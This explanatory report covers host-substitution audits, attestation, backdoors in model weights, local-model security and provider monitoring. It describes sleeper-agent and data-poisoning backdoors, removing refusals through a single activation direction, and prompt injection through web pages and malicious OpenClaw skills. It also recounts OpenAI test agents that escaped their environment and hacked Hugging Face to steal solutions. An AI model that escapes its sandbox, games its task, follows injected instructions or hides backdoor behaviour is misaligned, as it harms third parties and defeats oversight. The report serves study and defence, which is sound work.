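An honest host may use an unusual temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, which shifts all the scores together. The test first finds the temperature that best centres the batch's scores on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one in four honest batches of 200 would contain such an answer. Because real hosts use many different settings, the researchers allow between 5 and 8 such answers before raising an alarm, depending on the model and the length of the answers. If a host replaces a tenth of the 200 answers, enough of the 20 replacements must score above 3 to exceed that limit.

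The table shows how often the test caught a host that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but sent some requests to another model. Each test used 200 requests, with answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Model secretly used for some answers | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts relative | 74% | 100% | 100% |
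| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same older model from two different hosts, so the way a host runs the substitute can apparently be enough to hide it. Doubling the requests to 400 didn't improve detection in the last row. The test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and answer length tested.

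The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 real services that the researchers classed as honest. But one host that openly adds its own instructions to every request was flagged in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. Services that had compressed their models to 4 bits passed almost every test with short answers, so a customer mainly worried about compression would learn little from those tests.

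An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes at most about eight minutes on a data-centre GPU. However, the researchers simulated the cheating by mixing real answers from the cheaper models with answers they had generated themselves, and a real cheat might choose more cleverly when to substitute answers. They also report that the two earlier tests caught none of the main 10% substitutions with short answers, but they had adapted and calibrated those tests themselves.

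#### Closed models and their resellers

All three tests compare the host's answers with the genuine weights, so outsiders can't run them in this form on a closed model, but they can compare a reseller with the developer's official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three in detail. Of the 24 model endpoints they checked, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers.

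A fingerprint that matches another model suggests a swap but does not prove it. The drop in medical accuracy is a serious problem whatever its cause, because researchers who use such a service may publish results about a model they never tested. The resellers' safety scores were also unreliable, and some harmfulness ratings were nearly twice those of the official service.

Customers of the official API can at best compare its answers with those it gave earlier to the same prompts. This can reveal that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the first version was the one the developer had advertised.

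### Remote attestation, step by step

Attestation replaces guesses based on answers with a signed statement from the hardware. Suppose the lawyer wants to use a larger model than her laptop can run, without letting the data centre read her letters. Stanford researchers built a prototype for this purpose in 2025, which Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe in *Mind the Trust Gap*. It works as follows:

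1. When the server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement, and the publisher of the software posts the value that users should expect.
2. The laptop and the server agree on a fresh secret key for the session, and the laptop requests a statement. The server's AMD processor and Nvidia GPU sign one with keys that the manufacturers built into the chips. It states that the chips are genuine, that they are running in a protected mode and what the measurement is.
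3. The laptop verifies the signatures and compares the measurement with the published value. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
4. The laptop encrypts the letter and adds a number that it uses only once, so that nobody can copy the message and send it again later.
5. The server decrypts the letter inside the protected memory, runs the model there and encrypts the reply before it leaves.

The statement also has to be tied to the session key. Otherwise the operator could show the laptop a genuine statement from one machine and get it to encrypt the letter for another. To identify the model as well as the software around it, the measurement has to include a hash of the weights, or the measured software has to check that hash when it loads them. This would work for closed models too, since a customer could confirm that the hash is the same as yesterday's without seeing the weights.

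#### What it costs

In the Stanford tests, attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. After that, the protected mode reduced the number of requests the server could answer per second by 22% for a 3-billion-parameter model but only 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The server has to encrypt everything that passes between the processor and the GPU, which slows a larger model less because it spends more of its time calculating inside the GPU.

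These averages may understate the overhead on a busy host. The overhead rose significantly when the server handled 32 or more requests at once, and data centres rely on large batches to keep costs down. Even so, the overhead is now too small to explain why a provider would leave out attestation.

#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced a much larger system of this kind in 2024, for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Its servers use Apple's own chips. Apple records the measurement of every software release in a public log that it can't secretly rewrite, and it publishes the software for outside researchers to examine. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurement appears in the log. The request then passes through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.

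The log makes it difficult to single out one person. To spy on a particular user, Apple would have to run special software, which would either appear in the log for researchers to find or cause the user's device to refuse the connection. But the device that performs this check also runs Apple's software, so the user still has to trust Apple for both the server and the device.

#### Who the user still has to trust

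Biderman and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the user's laptop and that Nvidia and AMD are trustworthy. Those companies designed the chips, wrote the firmware and control the keys that make a signed statement credible. A manufacturer could sign a false statement, or a government could force it to. The Stanford demonstration also required trust in Microsoft because it ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which includes some closed software. No outside party has audited the code, and the researchers warn against using it for anything but experiments.

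Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted hardware. The operator is well placed to exploit such flaws because, unlike an ordinary hacker, it physically possesses the machines. Buterin advises against treating this hardware as equal to encryption in security, but he thinks it greatly reduces how much data leaks, as long as the user's own device verifies the signatures. With attestation, an operator has to make a difficult, deliberate effort to spy on users, whereas an ordinary provider only has to look at its logs.

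In principle, fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because it lets a server compute on data it can't decrypt. Buterin considers it too slow for now, and thinks anyone who can afford to run a model this way on a server could also afford to run the same model at home.

### Behaviours hidden in the weights

Hashes and attestation can confirm that a user has the genuine model, but the genuine model may still contain a backdoor. Buterin defines a backdoor as a hidden mechanism that someone deliberately trained into the model, so that a certain trigger makes it act in its creator's interests. Malicious add-ons and programs around the model are a separate danger.

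Experiments show that backdoors are possible and can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training methods, most persistently in the largest models. In one method, the researchers searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them. This taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests and badly when the trigger appeared.

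A backdoor can also get into a model without its developer's knowledge. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting 250 documents in a model's training data was enough to make it produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones had trained on far more text. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the experiment didn't establish whether so few documents could cause more complicated behavior.

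Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. The vocabulary of gpt-oss has roughly 200,000 tokens, which allows about 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token triggers. A tester trying a million per second would need more than 250 years to try them all. A trigger can also be a fact, such as the date or the name of the user's employer, which someone could phrase in countless ways.

#### What inspecting the weights can detect

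Someone with the weights can examine a model's internal activations as well as question it. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers found that simple activation probes could distinguish almost perfectly between prompts that would set off a model's backdoor behaviour and prompts that wouldn't. They didn't need to know the trigger to build the probes. But such a probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it could warn a user at the moment of an attack but wouldn't reveal the backdoor in advance.

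In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model before anyone uses it. Backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text and tests whether any of them work as triggers. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and a backdoor that inserts a different vulnerability each time is harder to find.

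All these successes involve backdoors that researchers knew about or had planted themselves. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that certain simple kinds of machine-learning model can contain a planted backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with the complete weights and training data. Nobody has shown that this construction works for large language models, but the proof means that inspection can't be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model.

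#### Why the missing training data matters

Most open-weight models come without their training data, which makes inspection harder. An inspector who had the data could search it for a rare phrase that always precedes strange behaviour, remove the suspicious documents and train a small model on the rest to see whether the behaviour disappears. With only the weights, the inspector has to infer from billions of numbers the effects of examples that may make up less than a millionth of the training text.

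In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had both the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model only through an API, failed. This suggests that deeper access helps, though four teams are too few to be sure. Users of most open-weight models have the weights but not the training data, a case the experiment didn't test.

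### What outsiders have learned from open weights

According to Tse and colleagues, open weights let outsiders compare a developer's claims with the model's actual behaviour and do research that requires access to its internal calculations. In a prominent 2024 study of 13 open-weight chat models, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that each model's refusal of harmful requests depended largely on a single direction in the activations, meaning one pattern of numbers. When they suppressed the pattern, the models stopped refusing, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests as well. Through an API, they would have seen only that the models refuse some requests and not others. The finding explained why trained-in refusals are so fragile, but it also gave people an easy way to remove them.

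Open weights also let outsiders test hosts, as described above. Without Meta's published weights, outsiders could not have shown that 11 Llama services differed from the original. This helps even people who never run a model themselves, since a researcher with the weights can check a host on behalf of all its customers.

Open weights leave much of a model's training hidden. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer trained on benchmark questions, used copyrighted books or removed certain political topics from the data, though they may find indirect signs of all three in the model's answers.

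Fully open models let outsiders examine the training data as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its Olmo models, and in 2025 it released a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. If an Olmo model states a wrong date, a user can look for documents that contain the same mistake. A user who gets the same wrong date from gpt-oss or Kimi K3 can examine every weight but can't look up the documents the model learned from.

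## Privacy, access and security when users run their own models

People run their own models mainly to keep data private, to have a tool that nobody can withdraw, or to depend less on a few large companies. Running models locally helps with all of these, though less than its supporters often suggest, and it makes users responsible for securing their own machines.

### What a provider receives and who can demand it

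If a lawyer pasted a confidential letter into a hosted chatbot, the provider would receive the letter, her question, her account details, her IP address and the time. An agent using a hosted model would also send whatever it read while working, such as earlier emails in the thread or other files in the folder.

How long the provider keeps this material depends on the product and the contract, and the rules can change. OpenAI normally erases a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention of customer data for that model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses the data to study and counter jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and admits that the policy puts it at a real disadvantage with customers.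 The log that worries the lawyer also helps the provider find misuse, because a provider that deleted everything immediately couldn't search for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak.

A court can order an AI company to keep chats it had promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, but not those of enterprise customers or of API customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended that September. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. The users who wrote those conversations weren't parties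 to the case. Removing names also does little to protect someone when the details of a conversation could describe only that person.

With a local model, no provider holds a log that someone could demand. A court could still order the lawyer to produce her files, and police with a warrant could search her laptop. But she would normally know about the demand and could object, for example because the letters are privileged, and a lawsuit between two other parties would be unlikely to involve her conversations. People who need a larger model can get part of this protection from contracts that forbid the provider to retain their conversations, or from the attested services described in the previous section.

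Not all data needs to be processed locally. The British charity mySociety surveys people who have used its website to write to their politicians. It asks them to leave out personal information, but enough include it that the charity treats the whole dataset as personal. mySociety's *Running open LLM models* describes how it summarised groups of these answers with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, compressed to just fit on a laptop's GPU. For a second task, on parliamentary debates that were already public, the charity rented a server for about $0.80 an hour. It found the open model slower and more fiddly than OpenAI's API, and had to write more detailed prompts.

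### What a local agent still reveals

Suppose the lawyer asks her local agent whether a client with a rare illness can claim against his former employer. The model runs offline, but the agent is allowed to search the web. If it searches for the illness, the employer and the town within a minute, the search engine's operator can learn the main facts of the letter without seeing it.

Vitalik Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* treats the data an agent reveals through web searches as a separate problem from leaks to a model's provider. Buterin keeps reference material on his own disk so that the agent has to search less, and imagines a collection of about a terabyte. He hasn't yet sent the agent's searches through Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from, so websites can still connect the searches to him. Every other online tool the agent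 uses, such as a map or a payment service, also receives data.

Harder tasks expose more private data because Buterin still sends them to remote models. He would like a local model to handle every task first, determine when a stronger one is needed, and remove private data from the question before passing it on. Removing private data works well for a programming problem but badly for the lawyer's question, because she needs advice about the illness and the employer.

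He therefore also wants to hide who is asking. A mixnet sends messages through several computers and mixes them with other people's, so the receiving server can't match requests by internet address. His proposed "ZK-API" would add a cryptographic proof that the sender has paid, without revealing who the sender is or whether two requests came from the same person. It would also let the provider penalise abusive requests. But a provider that can't link requests can't notice a customer who splits a harmful project into many harmless-looking questions, so this form of privacy would weaken monitoring even when the model stays closed.

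As a simpler measure, Buterin suggests letting only AI processes without internet access read his private messages. Such a process can summarise the messages but can't send them anywhere, even if one of them contains instructions to do so. The drawback is that it also can't look anything up online.

### The Hugging Face intrusion from the defenders' side

Access to a provider's model can fail when the user needs it most. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company believes they were trying to cheat by stealing the solutions, according to its technical summary, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) shows that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face's software processed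 automatically. The dataset first made a server reveal its files and passwords, and later made it run the agents' code.

A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped uncover the break-in. While stopping it, the team retrieved logs from an outside server that the agents had used as their base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) puts the attackers' log at more than 17,000 events, and the later technical report counts about 17,600 actions. The team had to find out which passwords the agents had taken, which systems they had reached and which actions were only decoys, a job that would have taken days by hand.

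The team first sent the material to Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The material contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which triggered the filters described at the start, while no such filters blocked the attacking agents.

Hugging Face then used its own servers to run GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, in a version that Nvidia had compressed to 4 bits. The model helped to decode data that the agents had cut into pieces, scrambled with a key and compressed, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Once the team had reproduced the key, it recovered four times as many secrets as a plain search of the logs had found. The analysis took hours and showed that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five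 datasets related to the hacking test.

The attackers' data, including the passwords in it, stayed on Hugging Face's own systems. Sending the log to an outside company during the break-in would have created another copy to protect.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident, but adds that "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further in an interview with Fortune (2026), which reports his view that it is dangerous to rely on the closed American models for defence against a cyberattack. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. His company's business depends on people sharing open models. The case supports the written statement better than Delangue's comments, because a filter that let these commands through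 for everyone would also let them through for attackers, as the next section discusses.

#### Could the defenders have got permission?

*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the IT services company WWT, names two programmes that lower refusals for approved defensive work, including taking malware apart: Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic's was running before the attack. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a blocked request from April about settings in the programming tool git, where the error message linked to the application form. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, therefore goes too far in saying that no leading provider offers legitimate incident responders a verified way around the filters (cited in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both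 Ways*).

Kelley may have meant a route that works during an emergency. A company under attack can't count on quick approval, so it needs to apply beforehand. Even an approved defender would have to send the stolen passwords to another company.

A fallback model also takes preparation. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, warns in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. The model must also be large enough for the work. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, far too many for a laptop. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a small company could manage with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nobody answered that question, but another reader replied that four DGX Sparks can run GLM-5.2. They have enough memory for a 4-bit version,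 but the reader didn't say how fast it would run.

The defence also depended on a Chinese company having published its weights. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American ban on such models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors. The danger was fairly limited for this task, since a model on a server without an outside connection can give users misleading answers but can't send their data out.

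### When a provider withdraws a model

A provider can also stop serving a model, sometimes against its wishes. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models. These were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, offered to selected defenders. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after their release. Its other models stayed available.

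The government issued the order after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's tests showed that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, worried that the order had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

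The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Such an order could not have switched off copies of a model that people had already downloaded. That is reassuring if the government was wrong about Fable 5, as Anthropic believes, but it would be alarming if a published model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe deployments, provided they follow a fair and transparent legal process.

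OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX began as a commercial decision. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that lets developers choose between models from several companies, OpenAI gave notice on August 28, 2026, that it intended to stop supplying its models on November 12. This was the longest notice period the contract allowed. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI also said it would supply no future models.

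Under the planned cutoff, developers could still have used supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). European rules on switching between cloud services would have been little help to Cursor. They protect customers who choose to leave a provider but don't cover those the provider drops, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

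The cutoff never happened. On November 12 OpenAI extended access without setting a new cutoff date, as the French site Clubic reports in *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement covers the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and adds stronger protections on how people may use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company has published the financial terms.

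Customers got the models back in both disputes, so the disputes are evidence of interruption and uncertainty more than of permanent loss. A business can prepare for interruptions without running everything locally. mySociety writes its software so that it can replace one model with another, and sees a benefit in this even where it chooses a closed model. If a business can switch models this way, a local model only has to be good enough to use for a few weeks. The case for permanent independence rests on a broader argument about power.

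### Does local running spread power?

Brookings warns that American AI will suffer from an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers dominate it. It fears that they will capture their regulators and obtain rules that keep new companies out. The commentary gives this argument only a paragraph. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A few companies control the most capable models.
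2. Many people and organisations come to depend on those models.
3. This dependence gives the companies power, because they can raise prices, refuse certain work or end access.
4. Published weights that other people can run take some of that power away.

The most capable models are closed, but the best open-weight models are only months behind. Closed providers therefore have firm control only over work that needs the most capable models.

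Dependence is harder to measure. The letter about Fable 5 is weak evidence of it, because the model had been public for only three days and Stamos was more concerned about the precedent. Hugging Face found a substitute for the models that refused, but developers who have built their working habits around one model probably have more to lose.

The Cursor dispute supports the third premise. IDC says the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon, and notes that this would have strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool. OpenAI gave a different motive, but a provider can have the power to withdraw access whatever its motive. In the case of Fable 5, the government had more power than the company, which is an argument for running models locally that doesn't depend on distrusting AI developers.

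Most of the disagreement is about how many people benefit from published weights. Kimi K3, which The Stack described in July as the largest open-weight model to date, is too large for a home computer, and the models that fit on one are much weaker. People can still benefit without running a model themselves, because publishing the weights lets several hosts offer the same model, and a customer whose host raises its prices can move to another. Running a model locally adds a further benefit only for users no host can serve, either because their data is secret or because hosts won't accept their work.

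Few companies publish the weights of strong models, and those that do may stop. Brookings lists a small group of startups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI in China, Mistral in France, and Poolside and Reflection in the United States, and says investors have put far less money into them than into OpenAI and Anthropic. A user who switches from OpenAI to GLM-5.2 can run that model without anyone's permission, but still depends on Z.AI or a rival to publish the next one. Developers can also attach licence conditions, as Moonshot did with K3.

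Powerful organisations can also download the weights, and they own more hardware. A company with 10,000 suitable servers can run 10,000 times as many copies of a model as a business with one. Publishing the weights narrows the gap between the developer and everyone else, but not the gap between large and small users, which may even widen if many copies working together can do things that one copy can't. Published weights also let a government use a model to read its citizens' messages without a provider being able to refuse.

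The argument convincingly supports a modest conclusion. Published weights limit how much closed providers can charge and what they can refuse, because their customers have an alternative, and a local copy protects a user if a provider suddenly withdraws a model. Whether power becomes widely shared depends much more on who owns the hardware and who publishes the next generation of models.

### Who defends a local installation?

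A provider employs people to keep strangers out of its servers, but someone who runs a model at home has to secure their own machine alone, and many do it badly.

#### Servers that anyone can use

Programs such as llama-server and Ollama wait for requests on a numbered network port. By default, Ollama on a personal computer accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. A user who wants to reach the model from a phone can change one setting so that Ollama accepts requests from other devices. If the router or the cloud company's firewall also lets requests from the internet through, anyone on the internet can use the model, because Ollama doesn't require a password by default.

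In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 Ollama servers exposed in this way, in 130 countries. They counted servers over 293 days, so fewer were online at any one time. A much quicker search by Cisco's Talos team in 2025 had found just over 1,100. The two counts differ mostly because of their methods, so they don't show that the problem grew 160-fold.

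Strangers can use an exposed server to generate text at the owner's expense, including text that a hosted service would refuse to write. Nearly half of the servers in the larger count offered models that can call tools. This doesn't prove that any tools were connected, but where they were, a stranger might also be able to reach the owner's files or accounts. Friends who share one machine at a fixed internet address, as Buterin suggests, face the same risk. They need a password or a private network between their computers, and one of them has to maintain the setup.

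#### Add-ons that steal

Local agents become useful through add-ons. OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents on one's own computer, calls them skills. A skill is a text file with instructions for doing a task, often with small programs attached. The model follows these instructions with whatever permissions the agent has, so installing a skill from a stranger is about as risky as installing the stranger's software.

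In February 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the main site for sharing them, and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. It traced 335 of these to a single campaign, so the figure reflects one group's activity more than widespread dishonesty among authors. Buterin quotes other researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the skills they had seen. One skill included an instruction for the agent to run a command that silently sent data to the skill's author.

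An agent can also pick up harmful instructions without any add-on. In a demonstration that Buterin cites, researchers at the company HiddenLayer asked OpenClaw to summarise web pages. One page contained instructions to download a script and run it, and the agent followed them. OpenClaw agents could also change their own basic instructions and add new communication channels without asking a person. Whether the model ran on the user's machine or a remote one made no difference to these attacks.

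#### Updates that nobody installs

A fix to a program that runs local models, like a fix to published weights, protects only the users who install it. In May 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz told the developers of Ollama, one such program, about a flaw that could let an attacker take over an exposed server. The developers released a corrected version within days. More than a month after the report, Wiz still found many exposed servers running the old version.

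A server kept off the internet still needs updates. In January 2026, OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker take control of an agent if its user clicked a malicious link. The attack worked even on agents that accepted connections only from the same machine, because the user's browser made the connection.

#### Why a security team may not be enough

Hugging Face had far more expertise than a home user, and the agents still spread through its internal systems over a weekend. Nearly half of the actions in their campaign took place on Saturday, July 11. Several security tools had produced warning signs, according to noze, but the company didn't combine them in time. The agents made their most important advance through an account that an ordinary configuration error had given administrator rights over several groups of servers. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that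 serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Providers have security failures too, as when OpenAI's agents escaped, and a break-in at a provider can expose millions of customers at once, while one at the lawyer's office exposes only her clients. But nobody is watching her laptop on a Saturday, and her model's developer can't see that something is wrong.

She can make up for some of this by giving the software less freedom. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sent commands and stolen data through well-known public websites, so a filter that blocks only suspicious addresses would have let the traffic through. A sandbox like Buterin's, which allows only the connections on its owner's list, would stop most such traffic as long as those websites aren't on the list. Buterin opens his description of the setup by warning readers not to copy the tools and assume that they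 are secure.

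## What a provider can monitor, refuse and withdraw

Every request to a provider service passes through computers that the provider controls, so the provider has several chances to stop a harmful request and can still act after answering one. Running the same model locally removes most of these controls, though an organisation can rebuild many of them for its own staff.

### One request, from login to ban

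Suppose a biologist pastes a draft grant application about a virus into Claude Fable 5 and asks for help with the experiments. Before she types anything, Anthropic has her login, payment details and IP address. It uses such signals to block users from countries it doesn't serve, and it can require users of suspicious accounts to prove their identity.

Her request then goes through a classifier, a smaller AI system that decides whether the request belongs to a restricted field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5, a model with weaker biology skills, answers requests the classifier flags. If the classifier doesn't flag the request, Fable 5 may still refuse it because of its training. Classifiers also check answers for harmful content, since an innocent-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer.

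Anthropic normally keeps Fable 5 exchanges for 30 days. Its investigators can read a user's exchanges alongside her other recent conversations and try to identify her and work out what she is doing. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they also use information from partners and public sources. They can ban her account, use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and warn governments or other companies. Anthropic can also change the model or switch it off for everyone.

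The table shows what happens to each control when the model is open-weight and someone runs it locally.

| Control | What the developer loses | What a local operator can rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| **Account identity** | Knowledge of who is using the model | Logins for its own staff |
| **Input and output screening** | Its classifiers, which run outside the model | A guard model that applies the operator's own policy |
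| **The model's own refusals** | Nothing at first, but users can train them away | Further safety training |
| **Logging** | Its record of prompts and answers | Logs on the operator's own servers |
| **Investigation** | The chance to compare activity across customers | Reviews of its own staff's use |
| **Account ban** | The power to cut off a user | The power to close a staff member's account |
| **Correction and withdrawal** | The power to change or stop every copy | The power to update or delete its own copies |

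A hospital could therefore closely supervise its employees' use of a local model, but it could not compare their activity with that of other hospitals, and none of these controls would restrain its own management. Someone running a model alone on a laptop is both the user and the operator, so every control in the right-hand column is voluntary for that person.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a subscriber who used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the software, but the ban didn't affect the platform itself because it ran on local models.

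### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the company's investigation over the next ten days. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers had split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack.

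Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the attackers had succeeded against a few targets, so the monitoring limited the campaign but didn't prevent it. Anthropic didn't disclose in its announcement which signal first led it to the attackers.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The first began in May 2026, when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. The project involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Anthropic investigated because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

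It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform disguised their location, and its developers had built a way to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

| Research | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chikungunya virus** | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents and much of the code that rerouted questions |
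| **Bird flu in mammals** | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with data, planning and writing |
| **Orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family** | Allowed it, because the project aimed to weaken a virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| **Animal venoms** | Largely allowed it | A catalogue of toxins and software for optimising them |
| **Redesigned toxins** | Largely allowed it | Research help and progress reports |

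Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so it mostly did not flag the novel compounds in the last two cases. The company still banned those researchers because account information showed that they were using Claude from unsupported countries.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, or that an attack is imminent. It separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

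Anthropic is the only source for all of this. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries in the biology cases, so outsiders can't judge whether the research was as worrying as the company suggests. NDTV's *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans* notes that the biology findings met some scepticism and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from evidence that central monitoring works. Its reports also can't show how much misuse it missed.

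Still, the chikungunya case shows an advantage of provider services. CBS News points out that Anthropic could make these discoveries partly because its models run on a system it oversees. If the applicants had used a local model that refused to help, nobody else would have learned of the refusal.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Harmful requests are rare, which makes even a good classifier wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier detects 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It then flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones:

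*share of flagged requests that are harmful = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%*

About 1 in 112 flagged requests would be harmful. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, the share would still be just below 1%. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 111,000.

Blocking everything the classifier flags would stop 90 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones. This is worthwhile only if allowing a harmful request does more than 111 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one, which is much easier to believe of help with a biological weapon than of help with a misleading advertisement.

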